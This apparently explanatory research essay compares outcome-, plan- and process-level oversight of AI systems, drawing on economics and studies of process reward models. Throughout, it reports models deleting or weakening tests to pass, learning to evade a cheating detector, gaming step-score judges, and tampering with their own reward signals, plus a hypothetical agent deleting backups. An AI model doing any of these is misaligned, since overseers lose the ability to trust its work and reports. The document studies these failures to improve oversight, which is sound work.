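Suppose a careful plan succeeds 95% of the time and a reckless one 50% of the time, and an overseer thinks a system is equally likely to be using either. In 1,000 such cases, the 500 careful plans produce 475 successes and the 500 reckless ones produce 250. Careful plans account for 475 of the 725 successes, so seeing one success raises the probability that the plan was careful from 50% to only about 66%.

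A failure would be more informative, since only 25 of the 275 failures come from careful plans, but the overseer wants to avoid failures. Each success multiplies the odds that the plan is careful by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, so five in a row raise the probability to about 96%. Distinguishing careful plans from reckless ones by their outcomes takes much longer when the failures are rare disasters. If a careful plan ends in disaster once in 1,000 runs and a reckless one once in 100, the overseer needs 326 runs without a disaster to be 95% sure that the plan is careful.

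Reading the plan may settle whether it is careful, for example if it includes skipping the safety checks. But readers make mistakes too. If a reader classifies 80% of each kind of plan correctly, a plan that the reader calls careful has an 80% chance of being careful. At an accuracy of about 66%, the reader's approval is no stronger evidence of a careful plan than one success.

Reviewing a plan can also expose side effects that nobody thought to measure. An agent told to make a website load faster might delete the backups to free up space. The site loads faster, and nothing seems wrong until somebody needs a backup. A reviewer who saw this step in the plan would probably object, even if no rule covered backups.

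*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) explains when a result is fair evidence about a decision. If the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't, the result helps the judge guess what they were. This is why 66% is a sensible conclusion for someone who hasn't read the plan. If the judge already has all the information the decision-maker had, the result adds no evidence about the quality of that decision, though it may improve estimates of the odds for similar decisions later.

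People find it hard to ignore the result when judging a decision. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students knew these odds. On average, they rated the decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

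In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the heart case. Participants rated decisions that turned out well 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than identical decisions that turned out badly. The gap was 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count, although the margin of error was wide (0.21 to 1.08). An overseer who reviews a plan after seeing how it went is therefore likely to let the result affect the score. Scoring the plan before anyone carries it out avoids this.

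### Cheating that doesn't work

Results can also hide failed attempts to cheat. A coding agent that can't fix a bug might delete the test that exposes it. If another test still fails, the agent gets the same failing grade as an honest agent whose code didn't work.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether automatic detectors recognise such attempts. They gave competition programming problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, and told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. It had up to three rounds, with test feedback between them. It could edit both its code and the test file in one version of the task, but only its code in the other. Hidden tests checked whether the code really worked.

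A stronger model, GPT-5.4, examined most of the 173,561 runs and marked those whose final files contained a shortcut, such as a weakened test or an expected answer copied into the code. Jiang and colleagues then trained seven detectors using two labels for cheating. The behaviour label counted every run with a shortcut as cheating. The success label counted a run only if it also passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Some detectors read the final files, and others used the model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

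The measure, within-problem AUC, compares runs on the same problem. The researchers pair each shortcut run with each honest run and count how often the detector gives the shortcut run a higher suspicion score, with ties counting as half. For example, if two shortcut runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the detector gets three of the four pairs right, so the AUC is 0.75. The final figure is the average across problems. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A detector can't do well just by learning which problems lead to more cheating, because both runs in a pair come from the same problem.

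When the model could edit the tests, the seven detectors trained on the success label scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at picking out shortcuts. Six scored below 0.35, worse than guessing, because they usually rated the honest run as more suspicious. Of the seven detectors trained on the behaviour label, six scored between 0.962 and 0.998. The seventh, which used only word frequencies, scored 0.946.

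The labels help explain the difference. The training runs with editable tests contained 11,003 shortcuts but only 294 successful exploits, so the success label put 97% of the shortcuts in the same class as honest work. Detectors trained on this label did learn to find successful exploits, scoring between 0.737 and 0.987, and most did so better than the same detectors trained on the behaviour label.

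The gap was much smaller when the model couldn't edit the tests. Most shortcuts in those runs succeeded, so the two labels usually agreed. When the tests were editable, the pattern also appeared in a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with scores of 0.45 to 0.70 for the success label and 0.84 to 0.995 for the behaviour label.

The prompt openly invited cheating, but removing the words "by any means necessary" did not reduce shortcuts when the tests were editable. The model took shortcuts in 19.5% of runs without those words, compared with 16.3% in the main test set. When the tests were read-only, removing the permission to cheat cut shortcuts from 22% to 0.9%. A more serious limit is that the test set with editable tests had only 333 successful exploits, 80% of them from three problems.

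The labels also describe the files at the end of a run rather than a plan written at the start. The study therefore supports judging what a system tried to do separately from whether it worked, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would have caught the cheating in advance. An agent might propose an honest plan and decide to delete a test only after its code fails, which would require process-level evaluation to catch.

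### The rewriting objection

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that plan-level evaluation offers a new kind of objective. Let a history be a complete record of an episode, including the plan, every step and the result. The rule "the plan must not use explosives" can then be rewritten as "the history must not contain a plan that uses explosives", and rules about steps can be rewritten in the same way. The original and rewritten rules allow exactly the same histories, so a sufficiently detailed rule about histories can separate good from bad wherever plan-level evaluation can.

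The argument depends on a broad meaning of "outcome". If the outcome is only where the mother ends up and in what condition, no rule about outcomes can distinguish a safe rescue from a lucky one. Such a rule can't limit risk either, because a record of what physically happened doesn't show whether she had a 5% or a 50% chance of dying. Rules about outcomes become equivalent to rules about plans only if the sceptic adds the plan and its risks to the record.

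The second part of the objection troubles me more. The overseer needs a standard for judging plans, and this standard is one more specification with its own satisfying set. Suppose it requires every plan to list its risks and give a precaution for each. A plan that lists six minor risks with sensible precautions would pass even if it never mentioned the gas main. Requiring the plan to list all serious risks helps only if the overseer knows what they are. Someone could test the standard on deliberately bad plans, but they would also need a standard for deciding which plans are bad.

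The coding model in Jiang and colleagues' study got round such a standard when they trained it with a penalty for work that the word-frequency detector scored as suspicious. By step 240, the detector's AUC on solutions that passed the visible tests had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The model still cheated, but its cheating code now contained few comments, and 339 of 344 shortcuts had a suspicion score below 0.5. Cheating returned to 46% of the passing solutions. A detector that used the model's internal states and played no part in this training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

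The regress has to end with somebody who can recognise a bad plan without consulting another written rule. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen considers a similar problem in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Some institutions require experts to make their reasons public, but the public can't always recognise good reasoning because experts often understand things that outsiders don't.

Economists have studied when it makes sense to judge the work instead of the result. They call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989) reviews research on whether principals should pay for behaviour, as with a salary, or for outcomes, as with a commission. If the principal can see what the agent does, paying for behaviour keeps bad luck from reducing the agent's pay. Under a bonus for success, an agent with the careful plan would miss out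 one time in 20, while an agent with the reckless plan would collect the bonus half the time.

Eisenhardt also argues that behaviour contracts suit highly programmable tasks, where people can specify the right behaviour in advance. A shop cashier's job is more programmable than a technology entrepreneur's. This complicates plan-level evaluation of AI systems, since people often want to use AI for tasks that nobody knows how to solve. Still, an overseer may be able to recognise a good plan even if they couldn't write one.

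A second standard still helps despite the regress, because a bad solution now has to satisfy both. If one bad solution in ten gets past the tests and one in ten gets past the plan review, only one in 100 gets past both, provided the two checks fail independently. If both checks miss the same solutions, one in ten still gets through. An optimiser that searches for solutions satisfying both standards could get bad solutions through more often than either figure suggests.

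### What the overseer sees, and when

The rewriting argument assumes that the overseer has the whole history. A grader that receives only the message "ALL PASS" can't enforce a rule against changing the tests, even though that rule is easy to write as a condition on histories. Asking for the plan is one way to give the overseer some of the missing information.

Rewriting a rule also doesn't change when someone applies it. In the example of careful and reckless plans, a plan chosen at random succeeds 72.5% of the time. An overseer who waits for a success and then reuses that plan has about a 79% chance of success on the next run. An overseer who can recognise careful plans and approves only those has a 95% chance from the first run. The difference matters most when a failure can't be undone.

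### What the system gains by cheating

Even an overseer who sees everything in time has to decide how the judgement affects the system's reward. Jiang and colleagues gave their coding model 1 point for passing the visible tests and subtracted λ times its suspicion score, which ran from 0 to 1. A cheat that passed the tests with the maximum suspicion score therefore earned 1 − λ, while an honest failure with a score of 0 earned 0. The cheat still earned more than the honest failure when λ was 0.5, but its reward fell from 0.5 to −1 when λ was 2.

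The results matched this arithmetic. After 120 training steps with a detector that used the model's internal states, cheats made up about 82% of passing solutions without a penalty and 81% with λ = 0.5. With λ at 2 or 10, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts without a penalty to 27–32%. The detector flagged the cheating under both weak and strong penalties, but a weak penalty still left cheating worthwhile.

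Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a related problem in which the principal can measure only part of an agent's work. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers have limited time and attention, so a bonus for test scores takes effort away from encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing. In their model, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when test scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to bonuses. A fixed wage makes sense only if teachers will do useful work without a bonus.

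Judging the plan could help by showing the overseer some of the neglected work. For example, a lesson plan shows whether a teacher intends to hold a discussion, though not whether the discussion will be good. But if the overseer scores only the easily checked parts of the plan, the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe comes back.

They also argue that restricting what agents can do can substitute for incentives, and that employers should use restrictions most when good work is hard to measure. For example, making a test file read-only prevents an agent from editing the tests, so no detector has to notice the edit. The agent can still copy the expected answers into its code.

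### Why watching can lead to conformity

Extra information about an agent can hurt an overseer, even though it might seem that the overseer could always ignore it. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that this can happen when agents want to look competent and their pay doesn't depend on performance. Holmström showed in 1979 that more information never hurts the overseer in moral hazard problems, where the overseer has to motivate an agent whose effort is hard to observe.

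We can put his main example in terms of an investment adviser. A market is equally likely to rise or fall, and an adviser is equally likely to be good or bad. A good adviser always recognises a coming rise but, if a fall is coming, can only guess which way the market will go, while a bad adviser always guesses. The adviser doesn't know which type they are and wants the client to think they are good.

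Suppose the client sees both the advice and what the market does, and expects advisers to report what they really think. The client would then believe the following.

| Advice | Market | Probability that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rises | 2/3 |
| Rise | Falls | 1/2 |
| Fall | Rises | 0 |
| Fall | Falls | 1/2 |

Predicting a rise is never worse for the adviser's reputation than predicting a fall, and is sometimes much better. An adviser who expects a fall therefore has a reason to predict a rise. The client can't rely on honest advice, and the best remaining arrangement is for the adviser to ignore the evidence and be right half the time.

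If the client learns only whether the advice was right, a success raises the probability that the adviser is good to 3/5 and a failure lowers it to 1/3. The adviser now has a reason to be right, and therefore to use the evidence, and the advice is correct 5/8 of the time.

This depends on how much better a good adviser is at recognising some outcomes than others. If a good adviser could also recognise at least three out of four coming falls, advisers could remain honest even when the client sees their advice. The client would then benefit from seeing the advice, because it would reveal more about the adviser's ability. Prat's theory is about people with careers to protect, but a system whose reward is an overseer's opinion of its plans is in a similar position. It may learn to propose what a competent system would normally propose, even when it has evidence for something better, so a move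 as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37 might never be played.

Prat finds that only fear of failure deters this conformity, and advises principals not to reveal an intended action before its consequences are known. Plan-level evaluation reveals the intended action first. *Costly transparency* (2012) presents a later model in which it is never best for the principal to observe both the action and its consequences when people already have strong expectations about the state of the world.

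These results don't rule out plan review, because an overseer may prevent enough disasters to make some conformity worth accepting. Basing part of the reward on outcomes would give the system a reason to use what it knows, but would also bring back the incentive to tamper with the tests.

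## Does rewarding sound steps work better than rewarding correct answers?

Besides reading a plan or checking a result, an overseer can score the steps a system takes in between. Most experiments on this process-level evaluation use maths problems, which have known answers and solutions that divide fairly easily into steps.

Suppose a café has 5 tables with 4 chairs each, and 2 of the chairs are broken. A language model has to work out how many chairs people can use, and it writes:

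1. 5 tables with 4 chairs each make 16 chairs.
2. 2 chairs are broken, so 16 + 2 = 18.
3. The answer is 18.

The answer is right, because 20 − 2 = 18, but the first two steps are wrong. The result of the multiplication is 4 too low, and adding the broken chairs instead of subtracting them cancels that error. An overseer who checks only the answer would give this solution full marks.

### Outcome and process reward models

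People can't mark every solution by hand, so researchers often train a reward model, which learns to score another model's work. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes the two main kinds. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. To train one, researchers sample many solutions to problems with known answers and label each by whether its answer matches. The café solution would go into the training data as a correct example.

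A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the steps before it. Training one requires a label for every step, and a person labelling the café solution would mark step 1 as wrong.

Comparing whole solutions requires combining each one's step scores into a single number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them. If the café solution's steps score 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90, the product is about 0.01, while a sound solution with three steps at 0.95 gets about 0.86. Multiplying slightly penalises long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 give about 0.60.

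*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for these scores. A model can generate many solutions and keep the one with the highest score, or drop weak partial solutions before finishing them. The scores can also serve as rewards in training. A flawed reward model usually does more harm in training, because the trained model can learn to produce more of whatever the reward model scores too highly.

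### The safety argument

In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun make the safety case for supervising steps. Their organisation was working on AI systems for tasks such as reviewing scientific literature. They argue that a capable enough system will eventually raise its score on a proxy by whatever means is easiest, which might include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If the overseer instead judges each step by whether it is sensible, the system has no outcome score to game.

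People already trust some work on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had never seen a very similar telescope succeed. The same approach could help with decisions whose results take decades to appear.

Ought concedes that training on outcomes can almost always improve performance on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way have replaced more structured ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun would accept a small amount of outcome-based training in systems that mostly rely on process.

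Uesato and colleagues also point out that judging steps can take more expertise than judging outcomes. For example, an overseer can reward a computer chip's layout for low power consumption without knowing how to design chips, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

### The early maths experiments

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each model generated 96 solutions to every problem, and a vote or a reward model chose one. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong, and had people look for faulty steps in 200 solutions with right answers from each of the main models.

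| What the model learned from | What chose the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then scores from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

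The first two rows have nearly the same share of wrong answers, but training on final answers alone left many more faults in the reasoning. In one example, a man uses 6 face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly answered 12.

Surprisingly, an outcome reward model removed many of these faults. It was trained on labels that depended only on final answers, yet its scores agreed with those labels 77% of the time and with people's step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a faulty step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside maths, because bad steps in other domains can produce good results. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

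The figures for faulty steps are rough. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators found it, and rise to 22.8% if one annotator was enough. Step rewards also don't account for all of the result in the last row. Another model started from the same human-written solutions, then trained on final answers alone and used an outcome reward model to choose among its solutions. Only 3.7% of its right answers had a faulty step.

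Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision about six months later. They used models based on GPT-4 and a harder set of problems called MATH. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in most of them. The researchers mainly chose solutions that their current process reward model rated highly despite a wrong answer, because it had the most to learn from those.

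They then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and let each reward model choose one. The process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the relative gain at about 8% and notes the significant labour cost of the data. On recent science and maths exams, where the models chose among 100 solutions, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model scored 63.8%.

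The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison wasn't clean. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with three kinds of labels. The large process reward model supplied two of them, a label for each step and a single label for each solution that counted it as correct only if every step was sound. The third kind came from checking only the final answer. Step labels worked best, followed by the single labels and then the answer check. So part of the advantage came from no longer rewarding solutions like the one about the café.

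The process reward model still missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag holding one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one for each colour, and gave the probability as 5/30. But Bob can return either of the two balls of the colour Alice moved, so there are ten ways. The process reward model accepted the undercount, which looked reasonable.

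The term "alignment tax" refers to performance lost by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax because it was both safer and more accurate, though they didn't know whether this would hold outside maths. They used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model trained to earn high scores would learn to exploit the process reward model's mistakes.

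### Where step labels come from

Paying people to label steps is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several that use Monte Carlo estimation, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. In its simplest form, Monte Carlo estimation has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often the final answer is right.

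Suppose a model finishes the café problem ten times, starting from the step "5 tables with 4 chairs each make 16 chairs". In two attempts it notices the mistake and reaches 18, and in one it makes the cancelling error and also reaches 18, so the step's label is 0.3. If nine out of ten attempts starting from "20 chairs" reach 18, that step's label is 0.9.

These labels work fairly well here because sound steps usually lead to right answers. They could be misleading for a coding agent. If the agent deletes a failing test and all ten continuations then pass the remaining tests, the deletion gets a perfect label of 1, though a judge who read that step would probably mark it down. A process reward model trained on such labels scores individual steps, but still by the outcomes that follow, so Ought's argument doesn't show that it is protected against gaming.

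AI agents' actions are commonly labelled based on later outcomes. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut than in maths and has to be estimated from eventual results. For instance, it is hard to say whether opening a particular file was right or wrong until the agent has used it.

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that ordinary reward models may not account for where an unfinished solution is heading. A judge who checks only whether the current step is correct would approve valid algebra even if it doesn't help solve the problem.

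Some labelling rules combine the two standards. Uesato and colleagues' annotators marked a step as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. They could judge both by reading, without waiting to see how the solution turned out.

### DeepSeek's return to checking answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without step scores. DeepSeek rewarded an earlier version, R1-Zero, for correct answers to maths and coding problems and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Simple rules checked the maths answers, and test cases checked the code. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

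DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's decisions, DeepSeek dropped them because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that a learned process reward inevitably led to reward hacking and needed retraining.

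The last objection also applies to learned outcome scores, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds of learned score for reasoning tasks. It used learned reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for its answers and their format, not for readability, which people also wanted. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This is a very simple process-level reward, since it scores the reasoning and ignores the answer. It made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance, so this time the alignment tax was positive.

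In November 2025 DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning. DeepSeekMath-V2 judges whole proofs, because correct answers do not guarantee correct reasoning. This avoids having to define a step, but the judge must still tell a sound proof from a merely persuasive one.

### Do outcomes contain enough information?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from steps, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This partly refutes the worry that final answers reveal too little for a system to learn which steps are good.

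For a task with 30 steps, a factor of 30² would mean 900 times as much data. An exponential factor such as 2³⁰ would mean over a billion times as much, but 900 times is still a lot, so the theorem is compatible with the advantage that Lightman and colleagues measured.

Total scores can reveal the value of individual steps. Suppose a task has two steps, with a choice between A and B at each. Choosing A twice earns 2 points in total, while choosing each once, in either order, earns 1. Comparing runs that differ in only one choice shows that A is worth 1 point more than B at both steps, although nobody scored the steps separately.

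The theorem assumes that the data have good coverage, meaning that the steps a good policy would take appear often enough in the situations where it would take them. Whole sequences of steps can still be rare. For example, if someone collects data by choosing A or B at random 30 times, each option appears about half the time at every step, but any particular sequence appears only about once in a billion runs.

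None of this settles the safety question. The theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the true rewards for the steps, and an answer check doesn't meet this condition if people also care about the reasoning. The check gives the same reward to a sound solution and to the one about the café, so more data of this kind won't teach a model to prefer the sound one. The coverage assumption can also fail when a strong optimiser finds steps that rarely appear in the data. And the theorem is about how many examples a learner needs, not how much damage the bad ones might do.

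### Gaming the step scores

A system trained on step scores can learn to write steps that look good to the judge. *AdaptEvo* (2026) reports a possible case in content moderation, where an AI agent decides whether posts break a platform's rules. A language model scored the agent's process on five things, including whether it got the facts right, applied the rules faithfully and gathered enough evidence. A separate outcome reward compared the agent's decision with a human reviewer's, giving 1 point for the same label, 0.6 for correctly finding a violation but naming the wrong kind, and 0 for anything else.

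The table compares average rewards in the first and last 12 steps of three 60-step training runs.

| Process judge | Process reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.936 to 0.981 | 0.569 to 0.455 |
| Kimi-K3 with a simplified rubric | 0.914 to 0.975 | 0.615 to 0.464 |
| Kimi-K3 with a different rubric | 0.635 to 0.813 | 0.652 to 0.731 |

In the first two runs, the agent's process scores rose almost to the maximum while its decisions agreed less with the reviewer's. Both rewards rose in the third run. Since the second and third runs used the same judge, the choice of judge can't explain the difference. A better rubric may explain it, but the two runs also started from different models, so *AdaptEvo* doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. The reviewer's decisions were imperfect too. In the main training data, the four human reviewers disagreed on 20.9% of the posts.

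The paper gives an example of how a lenient rubric could cause this problem. Suppose a rule bans posts that show severe graphic injuries, except in medical education. An agent might notice a wound, cite the rule and remove the post without checking how severe the injury is or whether the exception applies. A rubric that rewards noticing the wound and citing the rule would give that process a high score.

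*AdaptEvo* looks for weak items in a rubric by scoring several attempts at the same case. If nearly every attempt across many cases gets full marks on an item, that item does little to separate good work from bad, and the researchers consider replacing it. The revised rubric requires the agent to verify the conditions and exceptions that decide a case, so just naming the right rule no longer earns full credit.

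Maths models can game step scores as well. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a small language model to maximise the combined score that a process reward model gave each solution. The scores rose quickly, but the small model's answers hardly improved. In one example, its tidy, numbered solution to a geometry problem earned a high score despite a fundamental error.

They also scored this model's work with a second process reward model that was not used in its training. The average score was 0.51 from the reward model used in training but only 0.03 from the second, which suggests that the trained model had learned the quirks of the first reward model.

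One way to avoid a learned judge is to check steps with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses the declared types of a program's building blocks, which specify the kind of input and output each should have. Such checks need no step labels and can be exhaustive when they concern structure. But a rule that the first step in the café problem must produce a whole number would accept both 16 and 20.

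### Combining answers and steps

Training on answers alone gives a model no guidance when all its attempts at a problem fail, and step scores can help with this. In GRPO, the training method DeepSeek used, a model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If 4 out of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, and the model learns to produce more solutions like those four. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so there are no better attempts to favour. A model that has a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts about 44% of the time.

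Agrawal and colleagues use step scores in training only when every attempt reaches a wrong answer. When some attempts are right and others wrong, only the answers count.

Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their credits are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. A promising first step gets less credit if the steps after it are poor. Training then compares each credit with the average across all attempts at that problem. If a stylistic trick raises every credit by the same amount, the average rises by that amount too, so the trick brings no advantage.

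This protection doesn't cover every trick. Adding two trivial steps to the end of one solution, each scoring 0.9, would raise its first step's credit from 1.2 to 3.0 without improving the solution.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. These are its scores on two sets of maths problems.

| Reward used in training | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
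| Answers only | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| One combined step score per solution | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| VeriGate's step credits without the gate | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate | 41.6% | 27.7% |

The gate clearly helped in this experiment, since using step scores alone did much worse than checking answers. VeriGate's advantage over checking answers alone was less consistent, as another version of GRPO that used only answers beat it on MATH-500 with 44.4%.

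Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a larger one. Average scores across the six sets of problems rose by about 3 and 1.6 percentage points. The larger model's largest relative gain, about 50%, came from solving 3 of 30 competition problems instead of 2.

VeriGate also uses the step scores on the hardest problems, where they are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that high step scores matched correct answers reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions scored poorly. They acknowledge that the reward model's biases can still affect training on these problems.

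The method also does little to address the safety concern. If one attempt at the café problem reaches the right answer, 18, through errors that cancel out, and another gets 22, the gate uses the answer check and rewards the faulty solution. A designer could require both a right answer and sound steps, but training would then reward the model for gaming the step scores whenever it could get the answer right.

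*AdaptEvo* weights the two rewards by how much the researchers trust the answer key. If all four reviewers agree on a post and the written reason for the decision is well supported, the outcome makes up 90% of the combined reward. If the reviewers split evenly and the support is ambiguous, the outcome makes up only 27%, and the process score makes up the rest.

After 60 training steps, the researchers tested the agents on later posts, for which the platform's rules had changed. An agent trained only on outcomes chose the reference label 51.9% of the time, down from 53.3% before training. Fixed mixtures of outcome and process rewards gave 53.6% to 54.8%, and the adjustable mixture gave 55.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the adjustable mixture's small advantage over the fixed ones may be noise.

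## Can approving plans in advance prevent reward hacking over several steps?

An overseer can score every step of a task and still reward a bad plan. Reinforcement learning normally gives early actions credit for later rewards, so a system can learn to take a harmless-looking first step because it makes a high score easier to get afterwards. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests may learn to write easy ones. The tests are correct and the code passes them, so neither step looks wrong on its own.

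Some researchers have therefore proposed training a system on what an overseer expects each action to achieve, and ignoring what the action actually achieves.

### Approval-directed agents

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano first described approval-directed agents in 2014. His *Abstract approval-direction* (2015) defines such an agent as one that picks the action its human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". He compares it with a goal-directed agent, which picks the action that scores highest on a written-down utility function.

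The Outcome Pump is goal-directed, so its owner has to rule out explosions when making the wish. The owner of an approval-directed device wouldn't have to list the bad plans beforehand, but would have to recognise one when it came up.

Christiano notes that a formal version would have to define "the operator" and "upon reflection". In practice, researchers train agents on ratings from a real person or a stand-in, and an agent may be able to influence those ratings.

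### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call this influence tampering. Their example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings and might gradually change the user's preferences until they are easier to satisfy.

If the agent describes each action and a person rates it before the agent carries it out, the action can't affect its own rating. But the agent would have to wait for a rating at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, the person rates the other, and training uses only that rating.

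Suppose a robot can either tidy a room, which deserves a rating of 5, or press a button, which deserves a rating of 1 but adds 10 to the next rating the system records. If the overseer rates what the robot actually does, tidying gets 5 and pressing the button gets 11, so the robot learns to press the button. Now suppose the robot uses decoupled approval and chooses each action half the time.

| Action the overseer rates | Deserved rating | Average bonus from the button | Average recorded rating |
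|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Pressing the button | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The robot presses the button half the time whichever action the overseer is rating, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Tidying is still rated 4 points higher, so the robot learns to tidy.

Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average training update if it adds the same amount to every rating. They think many real situations don't meet this condition, because some actions could raise only their own ratings. Suppose the button adds 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, and the robot presses it a fraction *p* of the time. The average rating for pressing is then 1 + 10*p*, which exceeds 5 once *p* is above 0.4. The robot would therefore learn to press the button more if it already pressed it more than 40% of the time, and to stop if it pressed it less often than that.

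They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The agent's feedback was recorded as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or carry. In the table, the two rows on ordinary training and the last row give results for one family of learning algorithms, and the other rows give results for another.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
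|---|---|---|
| Recorded rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Recorded rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level. The tampering detector had caught every case when the researchers tested it on another agent, but the agent that trained against it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

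Most of the improvement came from using approval, before decoupling was added. The agents that learned from approval considered only the rating for the next action. They tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for the blocks. The approval came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, so it was probably much more reliable than a person's ratings would be.

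### MONA's objective

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind presented Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that uses this short-sightedness as its main safeguard (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The system optimises only the score for its next action, while the overseer considers the longer-term future when giving approval.

An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

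reward now + γ × (reward at the next step) + γ² × (reward at the step after that) + …,

where γ is the discount factor. An agent trained with MONA chooses the action that maximises

reward now + approval now.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing the action's results.

In an invented version of the coding example, the agent earns up to 1 point for correct tests and up to 1 point for code that passes them. Thorough tests are harder to pass, but the overseer gives them an approval of 0.5 because they will probably lead to better software.

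| Tests | Reward for tests | Later reward for code | Approval | Ordinary total (γ = 1) | MONA's score for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests, while MONA favours the thorough ones. If the overseer forgot about thoroughness and gave both kinds of test the same approval, MONA would favour neither. This mistake would make the agent less useful, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to write easy tests.

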